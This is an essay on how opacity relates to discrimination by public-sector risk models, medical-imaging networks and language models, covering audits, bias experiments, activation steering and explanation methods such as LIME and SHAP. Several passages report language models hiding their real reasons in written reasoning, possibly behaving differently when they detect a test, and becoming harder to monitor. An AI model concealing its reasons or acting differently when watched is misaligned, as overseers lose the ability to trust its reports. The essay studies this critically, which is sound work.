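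The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The rule used a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) covers more than 250,000 students and finds that the rule disproportionately affected those with a non-European migration background, although it used no data on origin. Detecting this disparity required measuring the rule's results as well as reading the rule.

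France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, gives households a risk score to decide which ones to check. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of the scoring model, which it had obtained from the agency. These versions used logistic regression, the same method as the imaginary bank, and traits such as a low income or unemployment raised the score. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court, claiming that the system discriminates against poor and disabled people. The code alone is not enough to determine whether the model wrongly flags disabled people more often than others, and CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

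Denmark goes further and uses citizenship directly in a model that looks for people who have moved abroad while still collecting benefits. Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases opened because of the model involved no fraud, according to Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). Judging whether foreigners face more needless investigations than Danes would require the same figure for each group. *Applied and Filtered* notes that Austria's employment service built an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers using factors that included gender and care duties.

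In most of these cases, a competent statistician could have quickly identified the problem from the list of inputs, the label or the results by group. Intrinsic opacity was a serious obstacle only in Rotterdam and perhaps in the childcare model, and even Rotterdam's model became fairly easy to test once the journalists could run it. The main causes were poor labels, skewed records, inputs that nobody had justified, and harsh use of the results, all of which would have done damage in a readable model too.

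### Apple Card: suspicion without a finding of discrimination

Opacity can also make a lawful system look discriminatory. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain why. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry.

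The regulator obtained the bank's records on nearly 400,000 in-state applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank judged each applicant on their own finances and credit history, and spouses who share their money can have very different histories. The regulator criticised the bank for explaining its decisions badly.

The couples had good reason to be suspicious, since they could see only a large gap and no explanation. But their comparison was a poor test because it assumed that people who share a household also share a credit record. The finding is also compatible with men and women getting different amounts of credit. If the mortgage and the main credit card are in the husband's name, the wife has less of a credit record, and a bank that treats equal records equally will still offer her less.

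### Which systems get opened

These examinations do not show how common discriminatory algorithms are. Investigators mostly open a system after somebody has complained, as in the childcare and Apple Card cases, so bad systems are probably overrepresented among the known examples. Owners who volunteer their systems may be unusually careful, as Amsterdam was, and the worst systems may belong to owners who successfully refuse to open them.

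Agencies often refuse investigators' requests for information. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how EPIC, an American privacy group, tried to learn about Fraudcaster, a commercial program that looks for benefits fraud. Many agencies never replied. Others sent contracts that required the vendor to carry out validation tests, but when EPIC asked for the results, agencies resisted or called them confidential. In Michigan, the MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. The courts and the public still do not fully know why it performed so badly. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer who had represented some of the accused did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

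A better estimate would come from examining every system in some group, whether or not anyone had complained. The Dutch data protection authority came close to this in 2025, when it reviewed the algorithms that the tax office uses to select returns and other cases for checks. It found that the office had not properly justified about half of them, more than 50, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The tax office disputes that this makes them unlawful. A missing justification does not prove unequal treatment, but it does mean that the office could not show why it was selecting these people for checks. The office is also not a typical organisation, given its role in the childcare scandal that brought down the Dutch government four years earlier.

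## Experiments on deep neural networks and language models

Most of the systems whose internals investigators have examined were simple enough for a statistician to understand. Large neural networks are what Søgaard calls inference-opaque, and much of the evidence about them comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers change one detail of an input, or one part of the network, and see how the output changes.

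### How a network stores a concept

Suppose a network that ranks CVs has learned to tell men from women, although this was not part of its task. There is usually no single unit that is active for women and idle for men, so an engineer can't simply switch one off to remove the distinction.

For example, two of the network's units have average activities of 4 and 2 for men's CVs, and 7 and 6 for women's. Both tend to be more active for women, but neither is specific to gender. The first may also respond to long experience, so an activity of 7 could come from the CV of a woman or of a man near retirement. Gender is represented by a combination of changes in both units, with the first increasing by 3 and the second by 4 from the average man to the average woman. Researchers call such a combination a direction, and a concept spread over many units a distributed representation. In a real network,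 a direction can involve thousands of units.

This arrangement lets a network store far more concepts than it has units. Two concepts interfere only to the extent that their directions overlap. In a layer of 1,000 units, the overlap between two random directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is typically about 1/√1000, or 3%, which leaves room for many thousands of nearly separate concepts. But each unit takes part in many concepts, so examining the units one by one reveals little.

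A network may also use concepts that nobody would think to look for. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one unit responded to both cars and cats, which seemed unrelated. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, now argues that the unit responds to a V shape that cars and cats have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. If so, the unit detects a single feature, and someone looking for a "cat" unit would have misread it.

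### Race in X-rays

A hiring model can work out a deleted postcode from hundreds of trivial facts. Medical images are a more surprising case because they have no field for race, and radiologists generally believe they cannot see a patient's race in them.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary neural networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Its measure is the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score for "Black" to a random Black patient than to a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On chest X-rays from three American collections, the networks scored 0.98 to 0.99. A network trained on one collection and tested on another still scored at least 0.95. Scores were lower for mammograms (0.81) and chest CT scans (0.87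 to 0.96).

The researchers then checked whether a more familiar trait could explain this. If the networks were really detecting body weight, for instance, weight alone should predict race well.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |

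None of the familiar explanations came close to explaining how the networks recognised race. Networks trained on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment could also do so, which means differences between hospitals did not fully explain this ability either.

The information about race was also hard to locate in the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square made almost no difference. A network that saw only one of the top three squares still reached about 0.87, although the middle square at the bottom gave only 0.60. The networks could still recognise race when the researchers filtered out the large shapes and kept the fine texture, even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

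When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on patients chosen so that each group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. This may be because the training set was smaller, or because disease matters more than a short list of diagnoses can capture. *SHORTKIT-ML* still detected demographic information among patients with matching diagnoses, which suggests that disease is not the whole explanation, though its detection methods agreed only moderately.

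Later studies have found some of the cues. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that technical settings, such as the position in which staff take the X-ray, contribute a lot. Even a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey carries some information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, however, describes networks that learned age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well, and worse still at other institutions. They seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

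This largely rules out hiding the protected attribute from the model, the simplest remedy for discrimination. Gichoya and colleagues could remove the racial information only by degrading the images so badly that they would probably have been useless for diagnosis.

### Does the diagnosis depend on race?

A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments did not test this, and they acknowledged that they found no new disparities. They based the claim on earlier work. One of those papers, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), found that networks were more likely to miss disease in under-served groups, such as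 Black and female patients.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find disease, froze its parameters, and replaced only the last layer with a new one that predicted race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network held a lot of information about race without having been trained to recognise it. But Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues that makes this less alarming. Networks trained to diagnose disease held about as much racial information as one trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Much of the information may therefore pass from the image through the network regardless of what the network has learned to do. Glocker's group also found that the racial gaps in diagnosis tended to disappear once they accounted for differences in age, sex and disease.

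In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found, by contrast, that models holding more demographic information generally had more unequal errors across groups. They trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays, varying the training method and settings. The correlation between the amount of information and the gap in errors was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and a wrong "no finding" result. This is consistent with the models using race and age as shortcuts but does not prove it, since the same training settings could increase both the information and the gaps.

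Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* by removing the information and checking whether diagnosis got worse. They used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the network's internal activity that a linear formula could predict from it, then retrained the final diagnostic step. If the diagnosis had relied on that part, its AUC should have fallen.

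| Characteristic | How well the network's activity revealed it (AUC) | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks held more information about sex and race than about heart failure, but their diagnoses depended much less on the information about sex and race. Diagnostic accuracy still differed by race. The average gap in AUC between the best and worst served of four racial groups was about 0.07, and removing information about race left it almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from differences between the groups in how common each disease is and how it looks on an X-ray, and partly from imprecise estimates for the smaller groups.

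The method removes only information that a linear formula can find. After this removal, a more flexible program could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. The diagnoses might therefore use race in a nonlinear way, although race and sex also ranked lowest in a test with nonlinear removal. Hospitals also often adapt a network to their own task, and the study did not settle what effect this has.

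On this evidence, racial information in a network is a reason to test it for bias but not a measure of the bias. In a small example, Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything except the lungs in X-rays. On images from another hospital, this lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.57, but it also made diagnosis less accurate (0.70 instead of 0.74) and did not narrow the average accuracy gap between races. When they instead cropped the images to a rectangle around the lungs, the AUC for race fell to 0.59, diagnosis stayed nearly as accurate as before and the gap narrowed slightly.

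Fairness also depends on where a model is tested. Yang and colleagues could remove most of the unfairness they measured with existing training methods when they tested the models on patients from the same source as the training data. On data from other hospitals, the models that had been fairest often no longer were. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait, models that were fairer on patients from the original source were less fair on patients from other hospitals. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a vendor's fairness figures and has to measure errors among its own patients.

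### Language models that judge people

Language models can pick up protected attributes from the way people write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, the newest of them GPT-4, on short texts that did not mention race, written in African American English or standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in made-up criminal cases, convicted them about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of standard American English. When asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training had apparently reduced these models' openly prejudiced statements without removing their prejudice about dialect.

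These models are old, and nobody decides criminal cases this way. But a model could pass a bias test that changes only the name on an application and still score a cover letter lower because of its dialect.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues changed the applicant's stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked commercial language models for a decision. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions closed the gap in approvals.

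Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions to avoid bias still work when the task looks more like real hiring. They used about 110 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four warnings against bias. With only this information, four open-weight models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps of under 2 percentage points.

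The gaps grew when the researchers added the name and location of a company and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because it rejected nearly everyone.)

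Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men. In real hiring, this could still be direct discrimination against white or male candidates. In another test, the researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models still favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

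Other hiring experiments found results in the opposite direction. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job advertisement. The models favoured white-sounding names in about 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. A large 2025 study by An and colleagues, which Karvonen and Marks discuss, found differences of only a point or two. Women came out ahead of men, but Black men came out behind.

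Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. Text-matching models mostly reflect patterns in the writing they learned from, while developers train chat models to give answers that people approve of. This training might lead some chat models to overcorrect, though nobody has established this. Karvonen and Marks tested another plausible cause, Meta's statement that it wants people "from all backgrounds", by deleting every such phrase from the company description, but the gap stayed about the same. Anyone can measure the gap by swapping names, but researchers cannot yet say where it comes from, even when they control every word of the prompt.

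These experiments therefore do not show that language models in general favour either Black or white applicants. A gap that depends on a paragraph about company culture could differ between two employers who use the same model. An applicant would need a test of the employer's prompt, which is usually secret, on the model version the employer used at the time. The models tested are several generations old, and Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which any real employer would include. A recruiter may also override the model's output, or look only at the candidates it ranks highest.

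A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic has studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researcher Neel Nanda discusses that work in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A CV experiment that looks artificial could therefore make a model look fairer than it is. This might explain the near-equal results in Karvonen and Marks's simplest setting, but the missing context could equally explain them.

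### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If this were an accurate record of how the model produced its answer, it would solve much of the problem of opacity, because a rejected applicant could read it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that the reasoning a language model writes out before answering can be badly misleading about why it chose that answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions together with worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In another test, the models had to say which of two people from different social groups had done something wrong, with only weak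 evidence about each. They often gave the stereotypical answer and justified it with the evidence, without mentioning the stereotype.

Karvonen and Marks found that models' written reasoning also fails to disclose bias in hiring decisions. Where models that wrote out their reasoning clearly favoured one group, they searched the text for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at greater length, changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The name must have affected these decisions, but the reasoning never mentioned it.

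Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems that the model cannot solve without it. Judging a CV is different because a model can find a respectable justification for almost any decision. For example, four years in one job can count as loyalty or as a lack of ambition.

Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding is about race or sex, but if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, an employer has even less reason to treat the written text as a record of why a model rejected someone, and running the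 CV again with a different name is a better check.

### Suppressing race and sex inside a model

Researchers can also intervene directly in the network's activity. Karvonen and Marks did this in four open-weight models, using the fact that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations.

The two units of the CV network can show how this works. The average activities were (4, 2) for men and (7, 6) for women. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction u = (0.6, 0.8) of length 1. To find how far any CV lies along this direction, multiply its first activity by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, and add the results. The average man is at 4, the average woman at 9, and the midpoint b is 6.5. The method moves every CV to that midpoint:

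v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activity, v·u is its position along the direction, and v′ is the new activity. Suppose a CV produces (0, 5) under a man's name and (3, 9) under a woman's. Their positions along the direction are 4 and 9, so the formula adds 2.5u to the first and subtracts 2.5u from the second. Both become (1.5, 7), so the rest of the network receives the same numbers whichever name is on the CV.

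The researchers used a separate set of short, artificial scenarios to find directions for race and for sex in every layer, after adjusting for how much each unit normally varies. They then applied the correction while the models screened the real CVs. If the directions had captured only a quirk of the artificial scenarios, the correction should have failed on the CVs.

The correction reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, including those with company descriptions, where written warnings had failed. It also reduced the bias in favour of candidates from historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) on smaller models removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt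 changed.

Karvonen and Marks measured how much the correction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, but Gemma-3 27B's fell by 1.1 and the smaller Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. In settings without bias, the correction changed the models' acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. These changes are small for most of the models, but MMLU does not measure whether a model still picks the best candidates.

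The correction has a narrower purpose than a complaint of indirect discrimination. If a model marks candidates down for long career breaks, and women take more of them, hiding each candidate's sex leaves the penalty in place. Similarly, in the X-ray experiments, removing race from the networks' activity hardly changed the racial gap in accuracy. The method also requires choosing in advance which attribute to look for. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, and a direction for another attribute, such as disability, might be harder to find.

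The repair also requires access to the network's activity while it runs. An employer can get this access by running an open-weight model itself, but usually not by using a model through another company's website. In that case, the owner's secrecy prevents the repair, even though the network's complexity would not.

### How much intrinsic opacity remains

Anthropic's research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, calls it a surprising fact about modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years, the company's interpretability team mainly tried to change this by breaking networks into understandable parts and working out how the parts fit together. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. It now works more on immediate safety problems, such as finding out what a model was "thinking"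 when it misbehaved. Nanda's team has also moved towards more practical goals. Full understanding is no longer either team's main goal, though this does not mean it is impossible.

Cammarata is more hopeful. He thinks much of what looks tangled in neural networks follows a logic that researchers have misread. One researcher called the blog post that set out this view the most important AI paper of the year, but *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the view little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. It isn't clear how anyone would calculate that figure, but the unit for cars and cats comes from an early image network, and explaining it is far from explaining why a large language model rejected a particular candidate.

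Objective opacity has shrunk mainly for questions that someone can specify in advance. An expert with full access to an open-weight model can now look for a direction that represents sex, suppress it, and see whether the candidate still fails. In 2018, when Kroll argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, an expert would have had to rely much more on comparing inputs and outputs. But if the candidate still fails, the expert has ruled out only one explanation, and nobody can yet list all the others.

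## Experiments on explanations: what they reveal and whom they help

A person refused by an opaque model may not need a full account of how it works. A post-hoc explanation is a short, approximate account of a model's output, produced by a separate method that examines the model's behavior. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that an approximation can be enough. In their view, a reason works as an explanation if it suits the purpose of the question, leaves the person better able to act, and is at least roughly true. Telling a borrower only that an algorithm rejected her application is true, but it doesn't help her act.

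People want explanations for different purposes. A borrower wants to contest a refusal, a regulator wants to know whether lenders refuse one group more often than others, and a developer wants to find the fault in a model. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

### LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to be right near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016, in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Transparency and Interpretability*, a reader for students. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a cover letter, and runs each copy through the model. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few inputs that gives nearly the same outputs, by making this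 total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, g(z) is the simple formula's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in the simple formula are the explanation.

The imaginary bank's three-parameter formula can be understood without LIME, but it makes a good test of the method. If the copies stay very close to the original, LIME will estimate that, for the applicant with two missed payments, three years at the same address and a predicted risk of 38%, each missed payment adds about 21 percentage points of risk and each year at the address removes about 2. For an applicant with no missed payments and the same three years, the estimates will be about 7 points and 1 point. These different explanations of the same formula are both correct because each holds only near its own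 case.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models' outputs change so sharply, even near a single case, that no simple sum fits them, though LIME can measure and report how poorly the sum fits. What LIME can explain also depends on the parts it divides an input into. For a photograph, it greys out patches, so it cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch.

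Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP, a widely used family of programs, applies the idea to a model's inputs. Suppose a lender's opaque model gives applicants an average score of 0.5, where higher is better, and gives one applicant 0.3. Given only her income, the expected score is 0.6. Given only her postcode, or both inputs, it is 0.3. The effect of each input depends on which is added first, so the method averages each input's effect over the possible orders.

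| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.10 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.05 | −0.25 |

The two values add up to −0.20, which is the difference between her score and the average. For a model with d inputs, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula for the value of input i:

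φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

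A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example, "had your income been 30,000 euros, you would have been accepted". A program finds this change by altering the inputs until the output flips, preferring small changes. The explanation shows people what to do next without disclosing the model's weights.

Usually, however, more than one change would have reversed the decision. The bank refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. It could truthfully tell the applicant with two missed payments that she would have got the loan with one missed payment, or that she would have got it after twelve years at her address instead of three. If the bank gives only the first explanation, she never learns that it counts length of residence, the input that works against recent immigrants.

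### What a score for postcode leaves out

The −0.25 for postcode is a good reason to investigate the lender. Postcode more than accounts for the applicant's low score, and without the explanation she might have blamed her income.

The explanation does not show that postcode stands in for race, which would require knowing who lives where. It also does not show whether postcode predicts repayment, or whether the model treats other people of the same origin in the same way. It is a poor guide to what would happen if the lender deleted the postcode and retrained the model. Her income made no difference once the model had her postcode, so the +0.05 for income is easy to misread as a sign that it helped.

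An explanation would reveal even less about the hiring model that inferred postcode from 400 trivial facts, because an accurate chart of the ten most important facts would contain nothing suspicious.

The result also depends on how the program fills in missing inputs, which it must do to calculate the expected score when only some inputs are known. It can draw the missing ones from all applicants, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the known inputs. Few readers of an explanation will know about this choice, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

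The employer that rejects everyone in postcode X shows how much can depend on this. Suppose its model receives each applicant's ethnic group as an input but ignores it. A score of 1 means that the applicant passes and 0 that she fails, so the average is 0.5. In group B, where most people live in X, only 20% pass. These are the Shapley values for a group B applicant from X:

| How the program fills in missing inputs | Ethnic group | Postcode |
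|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 0 | −0.50 |
| From applicants who share the known inputs | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The employer's lawyer would prefer the first row, which correctly shows that the model never uses ethnic group. The applicant's lawyer would prefer the second, which shows that members of group B are less likely to pass. Both rows are correct, but neither establishes whether there was discrimination. The first would still show no use of ethnic group however strongly the employer's rule affected group B, and the second contains less information than the pass rates of 80% and 20%.

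Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, point out that an explanation of one decision cannot reveal indirect discrimination, which is a pattern across many decisions. It can also raise a false alarm. If a lender uses race to make its error rates more equal, a counterfactual may show that an applicant of another race would have received a different answer. This looks like plain racial discrimination, although the lender's purpose was to make the system fairer. (A court might still object.)

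### Testing the explanations themselves

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, objects to post-hoc explanations in principle. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out this argument before replying to it. The paper also describes an experiment in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring accounts of untrained models, which had learned no patterns to explain.

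An approximate explanation can be useful even if it is wrong in places, as a street map can. The more practical problem is telling whether it is wrong about the case at hand. Researchers have devised several measures of an explanation's quality. One involves removing inputs in the order of importance the explanation gives them and checking how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. If the explanation is good, removing the first few inputs should reduce that confidence substantially.

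Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, using the same models and screen layout. No version did best on every measure. Versions that filled in missing inputs from all applicants ranked the importance of inputs in largely similar ways, while one that replaced missing inputs with zero ranked them differently. The measures were also a poor guide to what people found useful. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs were associated with lower confidence among their readers, although designers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

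*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reviews research showing that designers can manipulate explanation methods to deceive auditors or people subject to a system's decisions. A discriminatory model can then come with an explanation that mentions only harmless inputs. An auditor who receives explanations from a company but cannot run the model has no good way to rule this out. Such manipulation would not affect a count of decisions by group, because the count does not depend on the explanation.

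### Do people make fairer decisions?

Many organisations keep an official in charge of the final decision and hope that explanations will help the official overrule a biased model. An early experiment gave this idea some support. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four kinds of explanation to more than 160 online workers and found that some kinds were better at exposing fairness problems in the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment of particular cases. But the experiment measured how people judged a model, not whether they would correct it.

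In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model that favoured men. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the borrower's university, which in some cases was a women's college. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

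The chart helped people notice that the model was unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect on what they noticed when it used university. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women, so their decisions became less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart may have helped people rationalise the model's advice instead of questioning it.

The chart made people more accurate, but anyone who followed the biased advice would score well, because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid on time less often than men. An official who followed biased advice would also score well if the records reflected past discrimination.

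Halfway through the experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants also learned which universities were women's colleges. Without the chart, this information did not make decisions more equal, even among people who now recognised the bias. When the bias came from the model's use of applicants' universities, the information and the chart together did make decisions more equal. A plausible reason is that people needed the approval rates to recognise the bias and the chart to identify which refusals to reconsider.

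Schoeffer and colleagues found that an explanation can change decisions even when the advice stays the same. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical advice on all 14 biographies. The advice was wrong for six, always along stereotyped lines, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. One group saw explanations, produced with LIME, that highlighted the words the first model used, such as "research" and "kindergarten". Another group saw the same kind of explanation for the second model, which used gendered words such as "husband" and words such as "dance" that are merely more common in one sex's biographies. A third group saw no explanation.

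In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that explanations did not make people more accurate, whether they highlighted gendered words or words that seemed relevant to the job. People who saw gendered words distrusted the model and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw relevant words, but they overruled good advice as readily as bad. Because the advice followed stereotypes, their overrides still made the error rates for men and women more equal. People who saw relevant words accepted more of the stereotyped errors, and the gap in error rates between men and women grew.

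This result is troubling for anyone who relies on an official to catch bias, because a model that discriminates through inputs that look legitimate gets less scrutiny than one that discriminates openly, even if both give the same advice.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the problem disappears when people can see the model itself instead of an approximate explanation. Its 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's full formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight.

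People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output better, but they did not make better use of its predictions. They also corrected a large mistake less than people who could not see the formula. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The likely reason is information overload, because the difference almost vanished when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected such errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. The study did not examine discrimination, but an official who reads a formula case after case could miss an unusual applicant in the same way.

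Most of these participants were members of the public, and professionals might do better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included professional fraud analysts among their 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Still, the study suggests that an analyst's confidence is a bad measure of whether the explanations worked.

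Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In their experiment, 48 people made parole decisions on their own, with simulated AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of how biased the model supposedly was. The gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points without advice, 17 with advice and 11 with both advice and the chart. The gap between the sexes shrank similarly.

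However, each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three settings. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, regardless of the candidate's race, would on average show gaps of about 28 points alone, 20 with advice and 14 with the chart, which is close to what Daish and colleagues observed. They had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect the results, but this calculation suggests otherwise. Until someone repeats the experiment with equal numbers of decisions, it is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

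A review of experiments on AI advice, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), reports that explanations often fail to help people judge when to rely on the advice, and that in many studies they made people's judgment worse. Some experiments found that explanations led to better decisions, but where the AI is more accurate than the person, blind trust is enough to improve decisions. Explanations also do not reliably increase trust. Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, notes that they sometimes reduce it, which may be the right response to a bad model.

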